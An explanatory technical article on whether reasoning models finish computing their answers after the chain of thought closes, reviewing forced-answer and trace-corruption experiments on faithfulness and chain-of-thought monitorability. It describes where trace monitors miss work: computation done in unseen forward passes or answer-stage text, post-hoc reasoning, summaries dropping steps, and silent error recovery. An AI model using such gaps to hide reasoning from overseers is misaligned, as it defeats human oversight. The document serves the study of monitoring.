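# How much of a model's answer is computed after its reasoning ends

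## Where a reasoning model can compute its answer

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write out extended working before it answers. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were early examples. The model writes this working, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, between an opening marker and a closing marker. Everything after the closing marker is the answer stage. The design of these models does not guarantee that all the work happens in the trace. A model can close its trace before the work is done and finish it in the answer stage, either in visible text or inside the network, where nobody can read it.

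People read reasoning traces, or run automated monitors over them, to catch mistakes and misconduct. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its GPT-6 Astra model lists chain-of-thought monitoring among the company's internal safeguards. A reader of the trace has not checked anything the model works out after the trace ends.

### Tokens, layers and the forward pass

Suppose a shop has 17 boxes of 24 pens and gives away 13 pens. The product is 408, so 395 pens are left.

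A language model takes in a question as a sequence of tokens, chunks of text such as a short word, a piece of a longer word, a number or a few digits of one. The network turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on two open-weight Chinese models, describes a larger model with 61 layers and vectors of 7,168 numbers, and a smaller one with 43 layers and vectors of 4,096.

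Each layer of a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading models, has an attention step followed by a feed-forward step. The attention step lets each position collect information only from itself and earlier positions. The feed-forward step then transforms the vector at each position separately. After the final layer, the network converts the vector at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. A single run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it produces one token.

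The software then adds that token to the row and runs the network again on the longer row. The definition in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) fits the loop into one line:

$$f^{k+1}(x) = f^{k}(x)\cdot \mathrm{Dec}\big(\mathrm{TF}(f^{k}(x))\big), \qquad f^{0}(x)=x$$

Here $x$ is the question, TF is the forward pass, Dec is the choice of a token, and the dot means appending that token to the sequence. The same formula applies to every token the model writes, from the first word of the trace to the last digit of the answer. The closing marker is also just a token, and no separate module takes over after it to produce the answer. *From Reasoning to Answer* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the full sequence as a start symbol, the question with its instructions, the opening marker, the reasoning, the closing marker and the answer. Each token can attend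 to everything before it, so an answer token can draw on the trace, but it can also bypass the trace and draw directly on the question.

### What a written token adds

A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, however hard the question is. If a 61-layer model first computes the product 408 at layer 40 (an invented figure), 21 layers remain for the subtraction. Later positions can get the unwritten 408 through attention, but only from layer 41 onward, because attention at each layer uses the output of the layer below. If the model writes "408", the token enters the next pass at the first layer, so all 61 layers can use it.

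*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes the chain of thought as a form of working memory and the only way for information to get from later layers back to earlier ones. According to *Tokenization Constraints in LLMs* (2025), written tokens can carry information such as partial sums, loop counters and flags from one pass to the next.

The limit applies to steps that depend on the results of earlier steps. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) distinguishes parallel work from serial work. A single pass can do a vast amount of parallel work but only a limited amount of serial work. In the pens problem, a network can compute 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68 at the same time, because neither product depends on the other. It needs both products before it can add them, and it needs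 the sum before it can subtract 13. A capable model may well complete this short chain without writing anything down, but if a chain is too long for one pass, the model has to write out intermediate steps.

Korbak and colleagues distinguish the necessity of thinking out loud from the propensity to do so. A model that writes the intermediate result 408 before answering 395 might have been able to reach 395 without writing it. Korbak and colleagues also cite *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), one of several formal studies of the subject, for the claim that a chain of thought makes a transformer strictly more powerful.

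The model also does unwritten computation while it is still writing its trace. The pass that produces the word "multiply" may already compute 408 internally, and a later position can use that result. This gives the answer more to draw on, but it does not lengthen the longest chain of unwritten steps. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) points out that, for a model that reasons in ordinary text, the greatest unwritten depth in a whole response is the depth of a single forward pass, which depends mainly on the number of layers.

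Other architectures raise the limit. A looped transformer sends its vectors through the same layers several times before it produces a token, so its depth is the number of layers in the loop multiplied by the number of passes. A latent-reasoning model feeds its internal vectors back in where an ordinary model would feed in a token, and each such step adds to the depth of computation it can do without writing anything down. In September 2026, *The Information* reported that OpenAI had used looping in Astra. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) quotes the reply from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that the depth of the model's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". If that is right, Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning.

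A model's layer count limits how many steps it can chain together in one pass, but researchers have to measure how much arithmetic a particular model does within that limit. Sheffield and colleagues note that training can teach a model to combine several steps of reasoning into one pass without any added layers.

### Three places for the work

Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, write a model's output for a prompt $x$ as

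$$M(x) = (T, G, y)$$

where $T$ is the trace, $G$ is an optional explanation in the answer stage and $y$ is the final answer. Not every notation keeps $G$ apart. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026), for example, has only a reasoning part and an answer part. The separate letter is useful because $G$ is text. It goes back into the network exactly as the trace does, and it can carry the reasoning further.

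A model can work out its answer in the trace, in the answer-stage explanation, or in the unseen forward passes at the answer positions, where it produces the tokens of the final answer. Only the first two leave any text besides the answer itself.

How much the model has to compute at the answer positions depends on how far the preceding text has taken the problem. If the trace ends with "395" and the model answers immediately, it only has to copy the number, using attention to find it in the trace. It could also redo the whole sum from the question, and the output would look the same.

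If the trace ends with "408, then take away 13", one subtraction is left, and its result is below 400. If the model writes its answer digit by digit, the pass that produces the first digit has to output 3 instead of 4, which depends on 13 being more than 8. If "395" is a single token, one pass has to produce the entire result.

A trace may also stop at the plan, which is to multiply the number of boxes by the pens in each and then subtract the 13, with neither operation done. If the model then answers immediately, it has to compute the product in an earlier layer than the subtraction that uses it, and 408 never appears in the text. A reader can learn the method from the trace but has no figure to check.

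The model can also compute its answer in an explanation it writes after its reasoning ends. After the same plan, it might write "17 × 24 = 408, and 408 − 13 = 395" and then copy 395 as its answer. Because this arithmetic is written out, a person who has the whole output can check it. A monitor that stops reading at the marker that closes the reasoning trace would miss it.

### Answers longer than a number

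Many requests need an answer longer than a single number. A user might ask for a program that removes duplicate entries from a customer list, and the trace might end with a plan to sort by email address and keep the newest entry for each address. The model then writes forty lines of code in the answer stage. That code settles details the plan leaves open, such as whether capital letters make two addresses different and what happens to customers with no address. If the code treats blank addresses as equal, it will keep one customer without an address and delete the others, and nothing in the trace indicates this.

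The model has enough room for computation while it writes the answer here. Every token of code goes back into the network, so line 30 can build on line 5, and the program serves as working memory. The fixed number of layers limits how much the model can compute between one token and the next, but not what it can do over forty lines. A reader can see in the code how the model chose to handle blank addresses, though quite possibly not the reason for that choice.

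On questions of judgement, a model can compute much of its answer after its reasoning ends. A trace might list an essay's clear argument, thin evidence and missing references, and the model might then answer with only a mark, 62. The trace doesn't show how the model weighed these considerations against each other, and that weighing may have happened entirely in the one or two forward passes that produced the mark.

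The share of the work a model does after its reasoning trace ends varies with the task and, for the same task, with where the trace stops, so no single percentage describes a model.

### Answers settled before, within or after the trace

When an answer becomes final is separate from how much work is left. An answer can be final before the trace begins. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) calls this "post-hoc reasoning" and calls the answer the model has already reached a "pre-committed answer". If the training data contained the pens problem many times, the network might have 395 available as soon as it has processed the question. It could then write out a multiplication and subtraction that the answer never depended on.

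If the model settles its answer within the trace, that answer depends on what it writes there. If it had written 418 for the product, it would have answered 405. When the trace contains only a plan and the model had no answer before writing it, the model settles the number after the trace ends. This can happen even when the trace contains a full solution. For example, the trace ends with 395, but the explanation in the answer stage then treats the 13 as a number of boxes, and the model answers 96.

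Researchers often cannot distinguish these cases by reading the finished text. A trace containing both calculations, followed by the answer 395, is what we would expect whether the model committed to the answer beforehand or reached it through the trace. Researchers therefore have to intervene in the process, for instance by cutting the trace short and forcing an immediate answer.

### Faithfulness and monitorability

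A trace is faithful to the degree that it reflects the computation that produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) says that for a single step to be faithful, the network's internal activations must encode the step's content, and that encoding must contribute causally to the output. The multiplication written after the model had already committed to 395 fails the second condition because it did not contribute to the answer.

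Whether a behaviour is monitorable depends on the monitor as well as the trace. Li and colleagues call a behaviour monitorable for a given class of monitors if a monitor in that class detects it from the trace or response more accurately than a baseline does on held-out test cases. A behaviour can therefore be monitorable for an expert but not for a small automated classifier.

Neither property guarantees the other. A trace that stops at the plan can be entirely faithful, since the model did go on to multiply and subtract, and still be useless to a monitor that looks for arithmetic errors. Conversely, a monitor checking whether the model took the 13 pens into account could reach the right verdict from the written multiplication and subtraction, even though that working played no part in producing the answer.

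Faithfulness and monitorability also need different tests. Nobody can observe the computation directly, so *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) tests faithfulness through behaviour. A predictor sees the model's trace and answer for one question and has to predict its answer to a slightly altered one. If the question had 18 boxes instead of 17, a predictor would predict 419 from the plan alone. To test monitorability, the experimenters introduce something that changes the model's answer, and a monitor that sees only the trace has to detect the influence.

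Both kinds of result apply only to the text the monitor was given. Li and colleagues distinguish the raw trace from the processed version that a provider may release instead, and they warn that a summary can drop hedging, backtracking and self-correction. A summary can also drop intermediate results. If it turns "that makes 408, then take away 13" into "multiplies, then subtracts", the reasoning will seem to stop a step earlier than it did.

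## Cutting the reasoning short and forcing an answer

An experimenter can estimate when a model settled on its answer by cutting its reasoning short. The experimenter takes a finished reasoning trace, cuts it at some point, closes the reasoning and makes the model answer immediately. Repeating this at every step shows what the model would have answered at each point. These results are easy to misread because the model still has to compute each answer after the cut.

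### The procedure

Suppose a model's trace for the pens problem has four steps:

1. Multiply the boxes by the pens in each, then take away the 13.
2. 17 × 24 = 408.
3. 408 − 13 = 395.
4. Check: 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, which makes 408, so 395 is right.

To get the forced answer after step 2, the experimenter feeds the model the question, the opening marker, steps 1 and 2, the closing marker and a short answer prefix such as "The answer is". Whatever the model writes next is the forced answer $A_2$. The experimenter records it, along with the probability the model gave it. In general,

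$$A_i = M(q, \langle\text{open}\rangle, r_1,\dots,r_i, \langle\text{close}\rangle, P)$$

where $q$ is the question, $r_1$ to $r_i$ are the steps kept and $P$ is the answer prefix. The answer trajectory is the whole sequence $A_0, A_1, \dots, A_n$. $A_0$ comes from an empty trace and $A_n$ from the complete one.

Most experimenters treat each sentence as a step. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* that a model's answer may become fixed in the middle of a sentence, which this method cannot show.

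Experimenters also need a rule for when two answers are the same. Scalena and colleagues used a symbolic algebra program, so 3/2 and 1.5 count as the same answer. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, by Datta, Zhao and colleagues, includes a task where the answer is a search query, and it treats two queries as equal if their embeddings (vectors that represent the meaning of a text) have a cosine similarity of at least 0.9. It would be much harder to decide whether two forty-line programs are the same answer.

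### Reading a trajectory

Take an invented multiple-choice question with a seven-step trace, 100 tokens to a step, and these forced answers from $A_0$ to $A_7$:

C, C, B, C, D, D, D, D

The answer switches three times: from C to B, back to C, and then to D. Datta and colleagues define the index of the last switch as

$$t^* = \max\{\,i : A_i \neq A_{i+1}\,\}$$

and set it to −1 if the answer never changes. Here $t^* = 3$, because $A_3$ is C and $A_4$ is D. The new answer arrives with step 4, when the model has written 400 of its 700 tokens, so 300 tokens come after the last switch.

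The B lasts one step before C returns. Datta and colleagues call this a transient answer flip, and they count a change of answer as a flip if the old answer returns within three steps. The example has one flip, which accounts for two of its three switches.

To remove flips, Datta and colleagues smooth the sequence of answers by accepting a new answer only after it has appeared at $k$ consecutive steps. With $k = 2$, the B disappears and only the switch to D remains. But the rule accepts D at $A_5$ instead of $A_4$, which leaves a tail of 200 tokens after the last switch instead of 300. Smoothing can therefore lengthen the tail by removing late flips or shorten it by accepting real switches late. For the smallest model they tested, it raised the average tail from 555 tokens to 867 on multiple-choice questions and lowered it from 148 to 107 on search queries.

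A list of answers leaves out how sure the model was. It might choose D with a probability of 0.4 or 0.99, and a step can shift a lot of probability without changing which answer comes out on top. One way to capture this is the drop in log-probability. If $a$ is the answer the model gives after the full trace $r$, then

$$L_i = \log p(a \mid q, r) - \log p(a \mid q, r_1,\dots,r_{i-1})$$

is how far the log-probability of that answer falls when the experimenter removes step $i$ and everything after it. Say the full trace gives D a probability of 0.96, and cutting before step 4 leaves 0.06. Then $L_4 = \ln 16 \approx 2.77$. If cutting before step 5 leaves 0.48, then $L_5 = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The difference, about 2.08, is what step 4 contributed by itself.

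*Think or Not?* (2025) uses a single-step difference of this kind, with the sign reversed, but computes it for the correct answer instead of the model's own, so it measures progress towards the correct answer. The model's own final answer is the one to track for finding out when its answer became fixed, whether right or wrong.

### The 2023 experiments

The method is older than reasoning models. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) applied it to a 175-billion-parameter chat assistant on eight multiple-choice tasks. The model had no separate thinking phase. The researchers asked it to think step by step, then asked for the single most likely answer in a follow-up message. Its chains of thought averaged four sentences.

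Lanham and colleagues ran four tests, including an early-answering test in which they cut the model's chain of thought after each sentence and asked for the answer. On three sets of school science questions, the chain changed the answer less than 10% of the time. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, it did so more than 60% of the time. To sum up each task in one number, they plotted how often the forced answer matched the full chain's answer against the fraction of the chain kept, and took the area above the curve. Zero means every cut gave the same answer as the full chain. AQuA scored 0.44 and the easiest science set 0.02.

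How much the chain changed the answers on a task had little correlation with how much it improved accuracy. LogiQA, a set of logic questions from a Chinese civil-service exam, had the second-highest score at 0.26, although reasoning raised accuracy there by only one percentage point.

The adding-mistakes test put an error into one sentence of the reasoning and let the model continue from there. In one example, the model had to find 24% of 30%, and the error changed 24% to 20%. The model calculated 6%, found that this was not among the options, and picked 4.67%. Scores ranged from 0.52 on AQuA to 0.07 on the easy science questions, and the tasks ranked in almost the same order as in the early-answering test.

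For the filler-token test, the researchers replaced the chain with rows of dots, up to the length of the longest chain they had collected for the question. Accuracy did not rise on any task and fell slightly on some, so extra forward passes alone did not help this model. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses a version of the test that replaces the whole chain with a single "...", citing earlier evidence that non-repeating filler gives more reliable measurements.

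The paraphrasing test checked whether the wording itself carried hidden information. A language model reworded the beginning of the chain of thought without seeing the question, and the original model continued from the reworded version. Accuracy barely changed on almost all tasks.

Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes by measuring how often the answer changed between no reasoning and full reasoning. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than the one with 175 billion. On addition problems, the answer changed less often for larger models and for easier sums. A more capable model can do more of a given task without writing anything, so these 2023 figures are weak evidence about current models on the same questions. The researchers stressed that they could not independently observe the model's internal process,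 and that no single test could establish that a chain of reasoning was faithful.

### How early reasoning models settle

In April 2026, Datta and colleagues repeated the early-answering test on five open-weight models that have a separate thinking phase: four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. In their headline result, the smallest model, Qwen3-4B, changed its forced answer during the trace on only 32% of queries and wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change.

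These averages cover four very different tasks. The figures for Qwen3-4B are as follows, after smoothing except where the column gives both.

| Task | Queries with no switch | Switches per query, raw / smoothed | Tokens after the last switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 67.0% | 3.59 / 0.61 | 867 |
| Numeric answer | 23.5% | 7.15 / 1.64 | 1,193 |
| Search query | 63.0% | 0.85 / 0.41 | 107 |
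| Tool selection | 98.8% | 0.21 / 0.02 | 856 |

On questions with a numeric answer, the forced answer changed about three times out of four. But when the model had to pick one tool from a fixed list, the tool it picked with an empty trace was nearly always the one it picked at the end. Wang, McInerney and colleagues (2025) similarly found in *EAT* that another model could produce the right tool call very early in its reasoning on most questions.

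The 760 figure matches the average over the smoothed trajectories; the average over the raw ones is about 550. It also seems to leave out queries with no switch. If they were included, the tail for tool selection would be nearly the entire trace, but Datta and colleagues put it at 57%. If they are left out, the 856 tokens for tool selection come from about a dozen queries out of 1,000, and that figure makes up a quarter of the overall average.

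A long tail can also follow a wrong answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, accuracy was 5.2%, and 67% of the reasoning tokens came after the last smoothed switch.

Scalena and colleagues looked at jumps in confidence instead of changes of answer. In June 2026 they reported results for gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4, on two sets of mathematics problems, a set of logic puzzles and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. At each cut they recorded a confidence $p_i$, the probability of the most likely first token of the answer. The commitment boundary is the step at which confidence rises most:

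$$i^* = \arg\max_{1 \le i \le n}\,(p_i - p_{i-1})$$

If confidence runs 0.20, 0.22, 0.35, 0.95, 0.97, the boundary is step 3, where it rises by 0.60. The next-largest rise is 0.13, so the largest is about 4.6 times as big. Scalena and colleagues found the same median ratio for gpt-oss-20b over 3,119 traces. In that model, most of the rise in confidence usually came from a single sentence.

The position of that sentence depended mainly on the model family. Gemma 4 often reached its boundary after only 13–23% of the trace, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. Before the boundary, models often gave confident guesses that they later dropped. Sentences opening with words like "wait" or "but" were about as common after the boundary as before it, so such words don't show whether the model has settled on an answer.

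The definition of $p_i$ is somewhat ambiguous. The main text defines it for whichever answer is most likely at that point, while an appendix treats it as the probability of the final answer's first token. Under the main definition, a jump to a confident wrong guess could count as the boundary. This was probably rare, at least for gpt-oss-20b on one of the mathematics sets, where almost all the guesses after the boundary matched the final answer.

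### Which traces go into the average

Datta and colleagues included every query they sampled. Scalena and colleagues kept only traces in which reasoning helped, so they dropped a trace if the model answered correctly without reasoning or if the full trace raised the probability of the correct answer by less than 0.5. If a model gets 395 on the pens question straight away, its trace would count as "no switch" in the first study and would be excluded from the second.

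So the boundary positions show how an answer forms when the model needs its reasoning, but not how often the model needs it. A trace can also pass the 0.5 rule only if the full reasoning gives the correct answer a probability of at least 0.5. This excludes most traces that end in a wrong answer, which are the ones someone monitoring the model would most want to understand.

They also had to drop traces because of how models split up numbers. If a model writes numbers digit by digit, 49 and 420 start with the same token, so high confidence in "4" could mean confidence in either number. This problem affected about 9% of traces overall, but 57% of Gemma 4's traces on AIME 2025, a set of competition problems.

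*Stop When Reasoning Converges* (Min, Vaccarino and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across five reasoning models, 41–52% of reasoning tokens came after the model first reached its final answer. The count starts at the first step where the forced answer matches the final one, even if the model later switches away from it. If the forced answers run D, B, B, C, D, nearly the whole trace is counted as surplus, whereas counting from the last switch would give no surplus. With four options, a random guess also matches the final answer a quarter of the time.

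Liu and Wang (2025), in *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning*, used the stricter definition, the share of the trace a model needs before its forced answer stops changing. They tested a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. The most common value was near zero for simple factual questions, around 0.8 for two sets of mathematics problems, and near 0.9 for GPQA-Diamond and the 2024 AIME problems. On hard questions, that model's answer usually did not settle until late in the trace.

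### Stopping when the answer settles

Most of this research aims to save time and money by stopping the reasoning once the model has settled on an answer. But the last change of answer can be identified only in hindsight, because a model that has given the same forced answer three times in a row may still change it at the next step.

Min and colleagues applied two common stopping rules to complete traces and checked the forced answer at the first point where each rule would have stopped the model. Stopping once confidence passed 0.95 gave a wrong answer 44% of the time, and stopping after three identical forced answers gave a wrong answer 64% of the time. The model would have got some of those questions wrong anyway, but the full trace went on to reach the correct answer in 42% of the failures under the confidence rule and 55% under the repetition rule.

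Liu and Wang found the same weakness in live use. Stopping the 32-billion-parameter model when its answer repeated raised accuracy on the factual questions from 35.0% to 38.4%, but lowered it from 91% to 55% on one of the mathematics sets and from 73.3% to 13.3% on the AIME problems.

Some signals work better. Datta and colleagues trained a probe to predict whether the current forced answer would match the final one. Using the probe cut about 500 tokens per query from Qwen3-4B's reasoning and lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. Min and colleagues combined checks on the forced answer with a detector for reasoning steps that repeat earlier ones, which cut token use by 26.2% on average without reducing accuracy.

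Wang and colleagues proposed a much cheaper measure, which they call EAT, for "entropy after" the end-of-thinking marker. At the end of each paragraph of reasoning, they temporarily append the marker and look at the model's probabilities for the very next token:

$$\mathrm{EAT} = -\sum_{v} p_v \log p_v$$

Here $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, the entropy is 0.69. If their probabilities are 0.98 and 0.02, it is about 0.10. Measuring the entropy takes roughly one forward pass, while generating a full forced answer takes many. The rule stops the model's reasoning once the entropy stops fluctuating, and it saved 12–22% of tokens on two mathematics benchmarks without harming accuracy.

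One model can compute the entropy while another does the reasoning. Wang and colleagues had a small local model read the reasoning of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet as it arrived, and used the small model's entropy to decide when to stop the reasoning.

On questions the model could not solve, the entropy often never settled, so the model used its whole token budget. Counting those questions, the method saved no tokens on GPQA-Diamond. Wang and colleagues also warn that the first token is a poor guide to a long answer such as a program, because a model can predict with certainty that its code begins with an import statement before it has worked out the rest.

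### What a matching answer can mean

Suppose the forced answers for the four-step pens trace are 400, 398, 395, 395, 395. The last switch is at $t^* = 1$, and the forced answer becomes 395 once step 2 is included. By the measures above, the model had decided before steps 3 and 4.

But step 2 ends at 408, and the model had not yet written 395 anywhere. It had to subtract 13 after the experimenter closed the trace, in the forward passes over the answer prefix and the answer. In the uninterrupted run, it wrote out the subtraction in step 3 and may well have copied its final answer from there. The forced answer therefore shows that the model could produce 395 after step 2, but not that it had already computed it by then.

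The same match after step 3 is much less informative, because the prefix now contains "395" and the model only has to copy it. If $A_0$ had also been 395, the model could have got the number from the question alone.

A few controls can separate these cases, the most obvious being an empty trace. If the model already gives its final answer at $A_0$, with high probability and over repeated samples, the trace isn't needed to explain the match at later steps. This possibility matters much more for some tasks than others. Removing all of Qwen3-4B's reasoning lowered its accuracy by about 15 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 60 on numeric ones, according to Datta and colleagues.

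The experimenter should also search the prefix for the answer. In the pens trace, the answer first appears in step 3, but the forced answer matches it from step 2, so the model can do one step's worth of work without writing it out. The search has to allow for other forms of the same answer. On a multiple-choice question, for example, a trace may describe option D in full without using the letter. A second model, given the prefix but not the question, could check for this.

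How much the model may write after the cut also matters, because a model that can write freely may go back to reasoning. Wang and colleagues sampled complete responses to measure accuracy at each cut, and some of these summarized the reasoning before giving an answer. Scalena and colleagues let the model write up to 64 tokens. For numeric questions, Datta and colleagues used only problems whose correct answer is a single token and recorded the most likely next token, which leaves no room for visible working.

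If the correct answer is missing at $A_0$ and absent from the reasoning prefix, but appears in the first token after the answer prefix, the model must have finished computing it internally after the cut. Neither Datta and colleagues nor Scalena and colleagues separate their matches by whether the reasoning prefix already contained the answer. Their figures for how early a model reaches its answer therefore mix copied answers with ones computed internally.

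The same controls apply when the model stops on its own ($i = n$). A model whose trace contains only the plan may still answer 395 with a probability of 0.99, so high confidence after the full trace doesn't show how much computation is missing from the trace. Only the trace's text and the empty-trace answer can help determine that.

A model can use the last steps of its reasoning even if it could have reached the same answer without them. Scalena and colleagues call the steps after the boundary "epiphenomenal", meaning that these steps have no effect on the answer, and support this with a separate test in which they changed numbers on either side of the boundary. They caution that their method measures only the effect on a forced answer, and that the later steps may have other functions, such as supporting the model's replies to follow-up questions.

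*Efficient Reasoning via Constrained Optimization in Latent Space* (2026) instead lets the model keep reasoning. It estimates the value of a step by having the model continue ten times with the step and ten times without it, then comparing how often it reaches the correct answer. This method and forcing an answer can disagree, because forcing measures what the model can do with its reasoning so far, while continuing measures what answer it is likely to reach if it keeps going. After the plan in step 1, the forced answer is 398, but a model allowed to continue would probably reach 395 nearly every time.

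### The effect of the answer prefix

The answer prefix is text the model did not generate, and it can change the result. Scalena and colleagues used "Therefore, the final answer is" followed by the opening of a LaTeX answer box. Datta and colleagues used the start of whatever format the task required: a field labelled "answer" for multiple choice, an answer box for numbers, and a tool call cut off just before the tool's name. *STEP* (2026), which scores a model's answer after each line of reasoning, adds only "Final Answer:".

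*STEP* describes the resulting probabilities as directly reflecting the model's preference among the answers, given its reasoning so far, which seems too strong. Prefixes like these leave the model no natural way to indicate that its reasoning is unfinished, so it will produce a number or a letter even when it has little basis for one. Scalena and colleagues acknowledge this and call their wording "a soft intervention" that pushes the model to commit. It is therefore worth recording the probability as well as the answer, since a forced guess will often have a low probability.

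Without a prefix such as "The final answer:", the first token after the closing marker may be "The" or a formatting symbol, and uncertainty about that token may have little to do with the answer. Wang and colleagues found that for models released in early 2025, entropy was informative only with such a prefix. For newer models, it was also informative without one, though the prefix still helped slightly.

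A prefix also gives the model more forward passes. The experimenter chose the prefix's tokens, so they carry no intermediate results, but they give the model more room for parallel computation.

A sensible precaution is to run the whole trajectory with two or three different prefixes and see whether the last switch moves. Another is to compare $A_n$, the forced answer after the complete trace, with the answer the model gave without forcing. If the two differ more often than repeated sampling would explain, the forcing is changing answers, and the earlier points are suspect too.

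## Corrupting the reasoning and checking whether the answer follows

An experimenter can also make part of a trace wrong, rather than cut it short, and see whether the answer changes to match. If step 2 of the pens trace says 17 × 24 = 418 and the model answers 405, it took the product from the trace. If it still answers 395, the right number came from somewhere else, and it is hard to find out where.

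### Choices in the design

The procedure resembles the one for forced answers, except that a corrupted step $\tilde r_j$ takes the place of the original:

$$A' = M(q, \langle\text{open}\rangle, r_1,\dots,\tilde r_j,\dots,r_m, \langle\text{close}\rangle, P)$$

The answer survives if $A'$ matches the answer the model gave with its original trace. Experimenters usually report the share of traces whose answers survive.

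Experimenters can change one number, reverse a step's claim, alter numbers at random throughout the trace, or swap in a different trace. They must then decide what to do with the text after the error. If they put 418 in step 2 and leave the rest unchanged, step 3 still reads "408 − 13 = 395" and the model can copy the answer from there. If they delete steps 3 and 4, the text no longer contains 395.

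After corrupting the reasoning, some tests make the model answer immediately, while others, such as Lanham and colleagues' adding-mistakes test, let it continue reasoning. A model that must answer immediately can only recover from the error in unseen forward passes. When the model can keep writing, it may correct the error in the text, so a right answer is weak evidence of unseen computation. This difference explains much of the disagreement between published results.

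### Numbers before and after the commitment boundary

Scalena and colleagues corrupted numbers in reasoning traces to test their claim that the steps after the commitment boundary don't affect the answer. In gpt-oss-20b's traces on AIME 2025, they picked a fixed percentage of the number tokens at random, moved each up or down by 1 to 5, and forced an answer. In one condition they cut the trace off at the boundary and corrupted numbers in what remained. In the other they kept the full trace and corrupted only numbers after the boundary.

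| Numbers changed | Answers that survive a corrupted prefix | Answers that survive a corrupted tail |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

Scalena and colleagues take the gap as evidence that the tail has little or no influence. But the two conditions also differ in whether the model has any clean text left. When the tail is corrupted, the model still has the intact prefix, which alone reproduced the final answer on every trace in the test. The model could read the answer from the prefix, or work it out from there, whatever the tail contained. When the prefix is corrupted, no clean text follows it. They did not test a corrupted prefix followed by the original tail. If many more than 61% of answers survived in that condition, the model would be using the tail.

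The 72% figure also counts against the strong form of the claim, that the tail has no influence, because changing half the numbers in the tail changed the other 28% of answers. The tail seems to be redundant as long as it agrees with the prefix.

The prefix figures give a rough idea of how many numbers the answer depends on. If the model copied its answer from one place, about 80% of answers would survive at the lower corruption rate and 50% at the higher. If it needed two intact numbers, 64% and 25% would survive, which is close to the observed results. Individual traces surely vary a lot, but the model doesn't seem to be copying from one place.

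### Errors that the model can write its way out of

Research on how models recover from errors predates most reasoning models. In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) took word problems that GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B had solved correctly, changed a number in each solution, deleted everything after it and had the same model finish the solution. Human annotators then labelled every response.

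GPT-4 recovered more often when more evidence for the right number remained. If the error misquoted a number that had already appeared (for example, writing 26 for 24 in the pens trace), GPT-4 still reached the right answer 95–99% of the time, depending on the problem set. If the error was in a newly calculated number (writing 418 for 408 in step 2), it did so 74–79% of the time. If the wrong number appeared twice (writing 418 both there and at the start of step 3), it did so only 26–54% of the time.

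Llama 3 also recovered more often when the error was larger. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, it recovered from 32% of errors when the researchers added 1 to a number and from 79% when they added 101.

Yee and colleagues called a recovery faithful if the model pointed out the error, redid the calculation or wrote the right value straight after the wrong one, and unfaithful if the right number simply appeared later. GPT-4 mostly corrected errors openly, but Claude 3 Opus hardly ever did. After small errors on GSM8K, Claude reached the right answer 68% of the time but corrected the error openly in under 3% of responses. In a separate experiment, they also garbled ten characters earlier in the text, and Claude's recovery rate on GSM8K rose from 70% to 99%, almost entirely without comment. Apparently a model relies less on text that looks damaged, so a test with crude errors will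 underestimate how much it relies on ordinary text.

### Harder tasks, more errors carried through

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (September 2026), Jia and Mu ran a much larger test of this type. Their main model was Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model without a separate thinking phase. They kept 7,691 questions that it answered correctly in at least three steps. For each question, they corrupted one step, deleted the steps after it and let the model continue. On GSM8K, they changed a number or an arithmetic sign. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, they inserted false statements, such as a confident claim that a wrong option was correct.

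They repeated the test on two other models. The table gives the share of continuations that followed the error to a wrong answer.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 distill, 7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Gemma's normal accuracy on the three sets was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%, so it followed errors more often where it was weaker. To check whether the type of error explained this, Jia and Mu tested the missing combinations of error type and problem set. Changed numbers led Gemma to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on GSM8K and 64.5% of the time on the multistep arithmetic in BIG-Bench Hard. False statements did so 6.5% and 18.6% of the time.

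In a regression on all 28,584 continuations, difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation and the type of error for 0.8%. But the difficulty variable ranks four groups of tasks, with multistep arithmetic in a group of its own, so it also captures anything else that sets those tasks apart. The 29 MMLU subjects provide better evidence because they share a format and a set of errors. The rate across these subjects ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts.

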